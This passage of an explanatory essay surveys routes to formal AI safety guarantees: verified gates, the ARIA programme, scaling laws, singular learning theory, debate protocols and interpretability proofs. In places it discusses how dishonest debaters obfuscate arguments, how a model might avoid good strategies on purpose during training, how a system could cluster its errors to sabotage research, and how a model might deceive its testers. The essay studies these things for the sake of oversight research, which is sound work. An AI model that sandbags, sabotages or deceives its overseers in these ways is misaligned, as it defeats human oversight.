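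An error is worse when the system's own action breaks the assumption. Suppose the town later lets the same system send price offers to households, and a cheap hour at night produces a draw of 9. The requirement that the world model cover all relevant effects is meant to exclude such cases, but when the system gains the new ability, someone has to notice that the old model no longer meets that requirement.

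For errors of the first kind there is a formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then

probability of staying safe in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million per minute, this gives 99.86 per cent for a day but only about 59 per cent for a year. To promise 99.9 per cent for a year, the town would need an ε of about two in a billion. By the sampling rule in the first section, establishing that from records alone would take about 3,000 years of them without one excessive draw. It would be better to fit an outlet pipe too narrow to carry more than 10 cubic metres a minute. The proof adds a great deal when physics provides a limit like that, but when the assumption rests only on how people have behaved so far, the proof still depends on sampling, now in the world model instead of in tests of the AI system.

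The formula also explains why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for limited periods, after which a system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the backup could still make the situation safe from there.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson wrote one of the most substantial critiques of the plan. Ammann and others replied to it, as did Steve Omohundro, another of the 17 authors. Omohundro and Tegmark had already argued together that proof was the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality.

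Dickson first objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which anyone could deduce what will happen, and that society is even further from having one. His example is a machine that synthesises DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. Dickson thinks a precise answer would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which has two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

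Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws are complete for everyday purposes. Known physics predicts the result of every experiment to high accuracy at the energies found on Earth, away from black holes and the early universe. But nobody can calculate the course of a fever from those laws, which makes this answer weaker than it sounds. His more practical answer is that the synthesis machine needn't judge sequences at all. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the machine provably makes only those that carry the board's digital signature. That would be well worth having, but the board would still face the hard question of which sequences are safe.

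Ammann's answer keeps more of the original goal. She says one can show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a whole body, since each check involves a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. Because the test over-approximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one route to harm. The specification in the original example includes toxic chemicals, which don't have to get into a cell the way a virus does.

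She concedes that the approach does not suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It fits electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and individual quirks average out. A model could allow a chatbot's readers to respond in any way at all, as the tank model did for households. But some reader might then do something terrible after any message, so no message could be proved safe.

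Dickson's next point is that even a perfect set of rules needs a starting state, and nobody can measure one in enough detail. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Here the replies are strong. Exact starting conditions matter for exact predictions, Ammann says, but a safety proof usually needs only a limit that some quantity won't exceed. Omohundro's example is a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Its total energy

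E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes if there is no friction, so the weight can never be further from the centre than √(2E/k). Someone who knows only an upper limit on E can bound the motion for ever, without knowing where the weight is now. The proof for the tank works in the same way, since it holds for any starting level between 20 and 100. Dickson could still answer that springs and tanks have such simple quantities and that nobody has found one for a brain or an economy.

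His remaining objection is that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software on the *Perseverance* lander, which reached Mars in 2021. They proved that the code was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40. The physical machine may also differ from the one the proof describes, because of a faulty transistor or a back door.

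Ammann and Omohundro accept that every guarantee is relative to a model. Ammann argues that all approaches to AI safety rest on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit so outsiders can challenge them. The Ariane inquiry likewise asked for a declaration of each device's limits. Omohundro adds that engineers routinely apply symbolic models to physical things. They know where their models of steel and concrete hold, and people trust the bridges they build. He would tie a proof to a particular machine by using hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it.

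Bridges are a less reassuring precedent than Omohundro suggests, because building codes assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a structure that obeyed every rule and still collapsed, and a powerful AI system might be very good at that search. In an example Omohundro gives from computing, an attacker repeatedly accesses certain memory cells to flip bits in neighboring cells, and uses this to steal cryptographic keys. The chip's logic may be provably correct, but the attack exploits the physical layer below it. He proposes modeling that layer too, which is sensible but leaves the layer below it unmodeled.

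The objection about starting conditions is the weakest of the three. The one about physical reality depends on whether there is evidence that the model is accurate, which engineers can sometimes supply. The objection about missing rules holds for any system that works by talking to people, which covers most of what language models do now. Ammann's proof of uniqueness offers a way to still use a dangerous system, by asking it only formal questions that have one right answer. It is unclear how much useful work fits that format, and a developer who ignores the restriction can also sell the work that doesn't fit.

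### What became of the British programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs to the end of 2027. He planned to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped successful demonstrations would lead governments and companies to agree that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified gate.

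The programme was to have three parts: tools for modelling and proof, a team to develop specialised AI that would use them, and applications to physical systems. In November 2025 Dalrymple stopped the selection of the AI team shortly before applications closed. He explained in an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that four or five leading models in a row had exceeded his expectations, so he now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had already thought he would probably select nobody.

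The money went into the tools instead, and he widened their scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His "leading hypothesis" for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these connections but now use the internet, and AI enables more people to attack them.

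ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority, according to the programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*. First-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, would run to their scheduled end. The original plan had assumed that the most dangerous kinds of AI might not become openly available, but ARIA said that progress had proved this assumption wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

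*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, puts the amount moved into tools at £18 million. She writes that timely international agreement on gates has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It now aims to build an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and lets people review them. The toolkit includes a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, and a database that accepts a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. The first applications are in security-critical software. Her examples include cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and compilers, but not the firewall.

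Ammann still hopes to return to the original idea as the tools mature, with physical systems that have a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour has been certified. For now, the programme is using proof mainly to protect computers from attack, including attack by AI. Proving that an AI system is safe to deploy on a power grid is a different and harder task. ARIA attributed its changes of plan to the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of agreement, so they are not evidence that the task is impossible. But the programme has postponed the demonstration that would have tested the framework most directly.

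### Whether AI has made proofs cheap

The practical obstacle has always been cost. A decade ago HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, tested verified components such as seL4, a small operating-system core, in real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood teams of experts who tried to break in. But the work needed for a proof grew quickly with the size of the system, so hardly anyone outside such projects paid for one.

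There are good reasons to expect AI to change this. Writing formal proofs suits a system that sometimes makes things up, because the checker rejects every faulty attempt and trying again takes little effort. Dalrymple adds that a proof is much harder to fake than a good test score, since it has to cover all cases and not just the tested ones. Omohundro notes that a formal proof is typically only 4 to 10 times as long as the informal argument behind it. If a programmer has a sound reason to believe that some code is secure, an AI system should be able to turn that reason into a formal proof with a modest multiple of the effort. In her reply to critics, Ammann noted that the share of problems AI systems could prove on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition mathematics, rose from 26 to 63 per cent in one year.

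Benchmark scores don't show how much verification costs, however. Ammann gives no measured figure for the cost of a verified component with or without AI, and she lists how fast the methods will scale among her open questions. In mid-2026, ARIA's programme, which was best placed to know how far the cost had fallen, was still funding work to find out. Its funding call, open until 1 July 2026, asked applicants to find out which security-critical systems people could verify "today". Some teams would build and verify components, and others would attack them.

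AI may also speed up proof writing much more than the rest of the job. An AI system could in seconds write the few lines that prove the tank is safe, but finding out whether households might draw 9 cubic metres in a minute requires knowledge of the town. Ammann expects that as proofs become plentiful, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which have contained errors even in verified software. People will have to audit them, and she wants AI to help by drafting models and looking for cases that the modellers missed. A checker can reject a bad proof from an untrusted system, but it can't detect what the system left out of a draft world model. Ammann therefore also lists as an open question how far the benefit from AI will depend on the systems already being aligned and reliable.

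## The view that a theory of training can carry guarantees to larger systems

The verified gate does not explain what happens inside the AI system. Simon and colleagues, 14 researchers at American universities and institutes, want to explain it by studying how training shapes a network. In April 2026 they argued that a scientific theory of training is already emerging, which they call "learning mechanics" because they expect it to resemble physics. They hope to predict a few important quantities in a network without following each of its billions of weights, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following individual molecules.

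A theory of training is attractive for safety because what holds for small, harmless networks may also hold for a large one that nobody can safely test. Theory can already extend results from small networks to large ones for a few quantities, but none of these quantities measures safety.

### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues start with simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. A deep linear network, for instance, leaves out the nonlinear step between layers. Its equations show that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Realistic networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

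More results come from assuming that a network has infinitely many units in each layer, which makes the mathematics much easier. Depending on how the designer scales the weights, the internal features of such a network either barely change during training, even though its outputs do, or adapt to the data, as they do in most useful networks. Many theorists believe that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, but nobody has proved this or even stated it precisely.

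Experiments have also turned up simple laws. One concerns the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply it bends as the weights change. Along a single direction near a minimum, the loss is roughly ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h the curvature. The learning rule with step size η then gives

new w = (1 − ηh) × old w

If the curvature h is larger than 2/η, the multiplier falls below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last, which would make training diverge if it continued. In many networks, the curvature rises to about 2/η and stays there, and theorists can now explain much of why it stops rising.

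The fourth line of evidence is that theorists have learned to separate the effects of the many settings a developer chooses, such as the step size. The last is that networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause. But how similar they look depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

Simon and colleagues describe the benefits for safety as still prospects, and none of this work addresses what a system will do when someone asks it for help with a crime. They argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate, and that theory could identify the variables that matter. It could also give mechanistic interpretability firmer foundations. They want the theory's points of failure stated explicitly, as they are in physics textbooks, which would supply the list of assumptions that a safety guarantee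 needs.

### What an average can guarantee

They write that work in this field tends to emphasise "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". This emphasis is reasonable because neural networks perform far better than the rigorous bounds of older learning theory guaranteed or could explain.

An average can still support a guarantee of a kind. Suppose a theory predicted the average harm per request, in units that are never negative. A standard inequality then gives

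share of requests with harm of at least h ≤ average harm ÷ h

If the average harm per request is 0.001, at most one request in a million can cause harm of 1,000 or more. But a popular system might receive a billion requests, and this limit would allow 1,000 of them to be disasters. Also, nobody can yet predict average harm from theory.

Sceptics doubt that researchers will ever find a theory of training, since they have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that today's large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that other sciences also took decades. To the objection that language models are too complicated, they reply that a theory of some parts is already useful without a theory of the whole. Others expect AI to work out the theory by itself, but Simon and colleagues think that human experts will stay involved for some time and that people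 who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

These are reasonable grounds for expecting progress. The more important objection here is that safety depends on a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and they place their own field farthest from psychology. A guarantee that a system won't deceive anyone is a claim about psychology, so it would need the other two fields as well as learning mechanics.

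### Forecasting the loss of a larger model

The best-known success so far is the scaling law, an equation for how the loss falls as developers add computing power, data or weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing power (or data, or weights), L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, A sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and α sets how fast it falls. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text.

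Here is an invented example. Three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and reach losses of 3.70, 3.30 and 2.98. The improvements are 0.40 and 0.32, so each tenfold increase brings 0.8 times the improvement of the one before. According to the formula, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor. It must have started at 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.00, which puts the floor at 1.70. For a run with 10,000 units, a hundred times the largest so far, the forecast is

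1.70 + 2.00 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.52

If the third run had come out at 3.00 instead of 2.98, the same steps would have given a forecast of 2.61. An error of 0.02 in one measurement changes the forecast by 0.09. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes this effect and recommends repeating the small runs and leaving some out of the fit to test the curve.

The loss of language models did follow a predictable curve, but the advice drawn from the first curves was wrong. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts how Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss follows such laws over many orders of magnitude. They advised developers with more computing power to enlarge the model much faster than the dataset. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on four times as much data as the 280-billion-weight Gopher. Chinchilla used the same computing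 power and did better.

Researchers are still revising the formula. The 2022 version sums one term for model size and another for data, and *Skaling* (2026) reports that it errs systematically at the edges of the tested range. Adding a parameter that lets the two terms interact cut the extrapolation error to between a third and two thirds of its former size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the revised formula also gave a better forecast for a 1.7-billion-weight model left out of the fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that predicting large models has proved difficult, though with careful tuning the laws hold even for networks with a few million weights.

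*Predict before you train* (2026) ran a particularly clean test in particle physics. It fitted a law to small models and used it to forecast the loss of five larger ones before they were trained. The largest used 113 times as much computing power as any model in the fit, and all five forecasts were within 1 per cent of the actual loss.

Theorists can predict loss well, at least while the training recipe stays the same. When developers run short of good text and repeat it, the traditional scaling law predicts too low a loss at high computing power, according to *InfoLaw* (2026). Nobody can yet derive the law's exponent α from the data and the network's design. Researchers fit the law to past training runs instead, so they don't know all the conditions it depends on and discover its limits when it fails.

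Loss also tracks average ability. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which tested models of up to 600 million weights, average performance on tests such as mathematics, trivia and programming fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. This curve doesn't establish when a particular ability will appear (discussed in a later section), and it gives even less information about a model's dispositions.

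A forecast of average loss can be accurate to within 1 per cent even if the model behaves very strangely on some inputs. If the forecast loss is 2.5, that margin is 0.025. Inputs on which the loss is 10 higher than expected could then make up roughly one in every 400 without pushing the average outside the margin. A plausible lie, of the sort people often write, need not raise the loss at all.

### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

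Training a large model many times to find the best step size is too expensive. Developers would like to find it on a small network and reuse it on the large one, but under the usual set-up the best step size changes as the network gets wider.

The reason is simple. Each unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. If that layer doubles in width and training still moves every weight by the same amount, the unit's total changes by about twice as much. To keep the change constant, the developer has to halve the step. For hidden layers and the commonly used learning rules that move every weight by a similar amount, this gives

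η = η₀ ÷ width

If a network is made 32 times wider, its best step size should be 32 times smaller, so a best step size of 0.004 at a width of 256 becomes 0.000125 at a width of 8,192. Yang and Hu introduced the full set of such rules in 2021, under the name Maximal Update Parametrization. They derived the rules by working out which scalings let an infinitely wide network keep learning features.

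Learning rate transfer is probably the closest example of a theory that holds as systems grow, because it was derived mathematically and then worked on large networks. Researchers soon confirmed it on language models of up to 6.7 billion weights and have since studied it up to 10 billion, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). The first formal proof that the best learning rate converges as width grows covers only linear networks.

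Other kinds of growth are less well understood. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether settings carry over when a network gets deeper. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training, unless the developer also adjusts a setting that shrinks the weights. The best step size may also settle so slowly as networks grow that a small network is a poor guide to it. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) treats transfer to longer training runs as a major open challenge.

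What carries over in any case is a setting that makes training efficient, whatever the developer is training the model to do.

### Which solution training finds

Many settings of the weights can reach the same training loss, and they may behave quite differently on other inputs. A theory that could predict which of them training will find would therefore be far more useful for safety than a forecast of the loss. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is an attempt to predict this from the geometry of the loss around each solution.

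The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, u and v. If the loss is (u + v)², one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the loss. The low-loss settings form a strip whose area shrinks like √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss were u² + v², they would form a disc with area πε, and λ would be 1. A smaller λ means that more of the settings near the solution have almost the same loss.

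*Patterning* (2026) states the proposal for solutions with equal loss, where the theory favours the one with the smaller λ. When the losses differ, there is a trade-off. For n training examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

leaving out smaller terms. Suppose a network could adopt either a simple solution or a complex one that fits the data slightly better:

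| Training examples | Simple (loss 0.51, λ = 2) | Complex (loss 0.50, λ = 4) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 523.8 | 527.6 | simple |
| 2,000 | 1,035.2 | 1,030.4 | complex |

With 1,000 examples, the odds favour the simple solution by roughly 45 to 1, and with 2,000 they favour the complex one by roughly 120 to 1. A tester who studied the network at 1,000 examples would have learned about a solution that more data makes very unlikely. Someone who knew each solution's loss and λ could have predicted the switch.

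The theory does not imply that the simpler solution is safer. For example, "say what pleases the rater" may well have a smaller λ than "tell the truth". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, also notes that the formula is exact only for Bayesian learning, which considers all possible weight settings at once, and not for the step-by-step learning rules that developers use. It adds that researchers have seen estimates of λ jump as a network forms new internal structure, but mostly in small networks and with only preliminary checks.

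Ji and colleagues ran the newest test on a language model. They used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights and 154 publicly released snapshots from its training. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. They first switched off or altered parts of the network to identify a five-stage circuit that does this. Then they measured the geometry of the loss around each of the model's 144 components at every snapshot. Earlier methods explored this geometry by changing each weight by several times its own size, which altered the model's predictions, so Ji and colleagues kept to a region where the predictions stayed the same.

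If the geometry reflects the mechanism, a component should become more tightly constrained as it becomes more important to the task. Changes in curvature and importance between one snapshot and the next were moderately correlated, with a median of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, much of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, and curvature is an older and simpler measure than λ. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it didn't follow the growth of components already in the circuit.

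The result supports a link between geometry and mechanism on one easy task, which the model had only partly learned. A safety guarantee would need λ to predict which solution training will produce, and the experiment did not test this.

### Guarantees from a debate between AI systems

Another approach is to study what the training rules reward, without examining the network's internals. The asymptotic guarantee from the first section comes from this approach and relies on honesty being the best strategy in a debate between two AI systems. The debaters split a hard question into smaller claims until one is simple enough for a human judge to check.

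The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that it has a factor. The dishonest one divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which nobody can do in reasonable time. The honest debater therefore loses despite knowing that the argument is wrong.

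Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The game goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no. Bob, the estimator, states how likely a yes is to be correct.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
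3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these imply a different figure for the original question, in the direction Alice named, she gains points and he loses them. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and they repeat the process. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

For example, Alice's conclusion might depend on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, with neither player able to tell which. Bob can say that the conclusion is false and still give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her obfuscated argument no longer gains her anything on average.

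### What the debate theorem assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results that hold under certain conditions. An honest Alice can earn at least a certain reward against any Bob, and for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without needing vastly more computing power than she has.

Alice must know a way to split the question into subclaims that she can answer correctly. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability number s if the conclusion changes with a probability of at most s × e when each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most e. When two thirds of all studies support a drug, the claim that most do has an s of 4. A proof with ten essential steps has an s of 10, because the ten chances of error add up. If stability fails, Alice loses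 even when she is right, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

The theorem also treats human judgement in the last round as the truth, and it covers only average performance on questions from one fixed source. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) removes the second limit by offering a protocol with worst-case guarantees for the same class of stable problems.

The most demanding condition is near-optimal play. The theorem assumes that Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds almost as well as he can, and Alice has chosen almost the best strategy given his response. With an s of 4 and a depth of five levels, the theorem guarantees at most 5 per cent wrong answers only if both players come within about 0.0000024 of their best possible reward, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Alice's knowledge and the argument's stability can each fail on no more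 than about one question in 400,000. Real debaters might be honest under looser conditions, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

The proof also does not show how training would find such players. It shows that a good, reasonably small Bob exists by constructing one. Nobody could carry out this construction, because it needs the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should therefore be at the centre of research on such schemes.

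An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors on the July 2026 version.

### From a theorem to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind when they sketched their safety case for an AI research assistant. The assistant works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, does what would otherwise take one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

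The developers would look for diminishing returns as evidence that training has brought the debaters close to optimal play, but a model may also stop improving because it deliberately avoids certain good strategies. One proposed check is to stop training one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't avoiding good strategies. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out such avoidance, and they call their belief that it is the main danger "mostly a hunch".

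The claim that near-optimal play produces mostly correct answers depends on the theorem and on the judges, who in practice would be AI models imitating people. Random mistakes by the judges should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases would not. A debater could also define a word differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice.

During use, debates continue on every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the system on the results. The first section gave a limit on total loss for this kind of retraining, which assumed a perfect training objective. If even optimal players err with frequency ε′, the limit becomes

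ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

up to constant factors. As before, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of steps. The average loss per step no longer shrinks towards zero but levels off at around ρ × ε′.

The developers must also show that the assistant can't do unacceptable damage with the few errors that remain. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions. If errors occur at random, only about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But a system that chooses when to make errors could make ten in one run out of every ten and still have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, and they reset the datacentre so that runs can't build on one another. The error rate doesn't measure whether errors cluster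 within a run, so the developers would also need a separate reason to believe that they don't.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules can still reveal information they should keep private. The experimental evidence is also limited. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings come from tests in which the experimenters artificially handicapped the judge by withholding reference material. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

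### What would cover a distribution shift

Scaling laws and the debate theorem both assume that the source of the data stays the same. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that a change of source can alter the scaling curve. A forecast fitted to one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

There is a simple way to carry an error rate from one source to another if the two are similar enough. Suppose no input is more than w times as common in use as it was in training. Then

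failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in training

If w is 20, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent can rise to at most 2 per cent. But if users send inputs that could never have come up in training, no finite w exists and the bound is useless. A system that has just gained a new tool will receive many such inputs.

To carry guarantees beyond the test environment, a theory would have to explain how a network treats inputs unlike its training data. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems, because a network's behaviour depends on which patterns in the data it has learned. Singular learning theory might eventually help show which solution a network has adopted when several give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere.

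Buhl and colleagues' retraining avoids the need for such a theory by turning new inputs into training data. This is acceptable only if the developers can tolerate the errors the system makes before it is retrained. For high-stakes uses, they suggest generating several candidate actions and training on those before the system carries any of them out. They also hope to find "bad contexts", inputs on which a model would behave differently, and add them to training. They are far from confident that either idea will work. Finding bad contexts would help with the inputs that make w largest, but only those that researchers can produce. Yudkowsky and Soares objected that researchers cannot produce a real opportunity to take over.

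## The view that a trained network can be explained well enough to bound its behaviour

Researchers who cannot produce the inputs that matter most might still work out what a network would do with them by studying how it computes its outputs. Someone who has traced a pocket calculator's adding circuit, and seen that each column adds two digits and a carry, knows without testing every pair that it will add any two ten-digit numbers correctly. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability want the same kind of knowledge about trained networks, which nobody designed by hand. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, and for circuits, which are the connected parts that compute some features from others.

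Most of this work describes trained networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how to turn such a description into a bound on a model's performance.

### Proofs about 151 small networks

Gross and colleagues chose a very easy task, finding the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to run them all and compare the proofs with the actual results. They trained 151 transformers (the kind of network behind current language models), each with one layer and different random starting weights. On average, the transformers got 99.92 per cent of the sequences right.

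A transformer contains an operation called attention, which gives each input item a weight and mixes the items in proportion to their weights. In these networks, the weight depended almost entirely on the size of the number. Raising a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.44. The network then copied the number with the most weight to its output.

This already supports a claim about sequences that nobody has run. The hardest case is a number competing with three copies of the next number down, such as 63 against three 62s. The share of the weight that goes to 63 is then

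3.44 ÷ (3.44 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 53 per cent

so the largest number gets more than half the weight whatever the other three are. It isn't a proof yet. The figure of 3.44 is an average, the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, and other parts of the network add small disturbances.

To deal with these, Gross and colleagues built each proof from two parts. The first is a theorem that, for every network of this design, a certain program given the network's weights will never return a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on one network. Where the interpretation leaves part of the network unexplained, the program gives that part whatever value would reduce accuracy most. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

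They wrote 102 of these programs. The table shows four.

| Approach | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately and assume the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

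The second approach relies on a mathematical property of attention. If the network is right on every sequence that contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on the sequences that mix them, so most cases don't need to be checked. The third approach avoids checking even the remaining cases one by one, but it has to simplify parts of the network, which lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

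Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to assess explanations. An explanation that sounds plausible but leaves out something important will give a poor bound.

The main obstacle was the way small errors build up. Three matrices together produce the attention weights. Simplifying each one introduced only a slight error, but the worst possible combination of the three errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the resulting bound useless. For example, if 100 errors of size 0.01 are each equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues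 suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out, and suggested that researchers might settle for arguments about the typical case.

### From four numbers to a story-writing model

Someone also had to write each proof by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this for language models, using a crosscoder. This is a second network that re-describes the activity in many layers of the first one as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The proof then goes through the model one layer at a time:

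error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the upper limit on the total error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error added by any one layer.

The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple English stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same unit at once, so the researchers penalised this when they trained the crosscoder. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved about 60 per cent of the performance, up from 10 per cent, but the bound for the whole model was still not meaningful.

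Another approach tries to certify that an explanation holds for all inputs close to one that a researcher has studied. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did this for up to four layers of a synthetic transformer, but its certificates did not cover the effect of swapping one word for another. Two years after the first compact proofs, nobody appears to have a useful proof of this kind for a whole language model, even a small one.

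### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, no longer demands proof. Its researchers want to use a network's weights to estimate how often it will fail, and they start by presuming that quantities are independent unless they find a reason to think otherwise.

Here is an invented example. A system will do something catastrophic only if three internal conditions hold at once, and an analysis of the weights shows that each holds on one request in 1,000. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe on any request is

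1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a billion

Now someone discovers that the second and third conditions depend on the same feature, so that the third holds whenever the second does. The estimate becomes

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = one in a million

The expected number of catastrophes over a billion requests has risen from one to 1,000. Testers who ran 100,000 requests would probably have seen none in either case. An estimate of this kind is called a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned by a further fact about the network. Here, the estimate made without that fact understated the risk by a factor of 1,000.

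The Alignment Research Center's method presumes that the cases you have checked are no evidence about the rest. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, illustrates this by estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose you check 1,000 at random and find that 530 do. A pollster would estimate 53 per cent. The center's method starts from 50 per cent, because nothing obvious favours either answer, and adjusts only for the 30 extra numbers you found, which raises the estimate to 50.000003 per cent. By the same rule, an AI system's good behaviour on 1,000 requests would not count towards predicting its behaviour on untried ones, which is the caution one would want if the system might be trying to deceive its testers.

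### Beating random sampling

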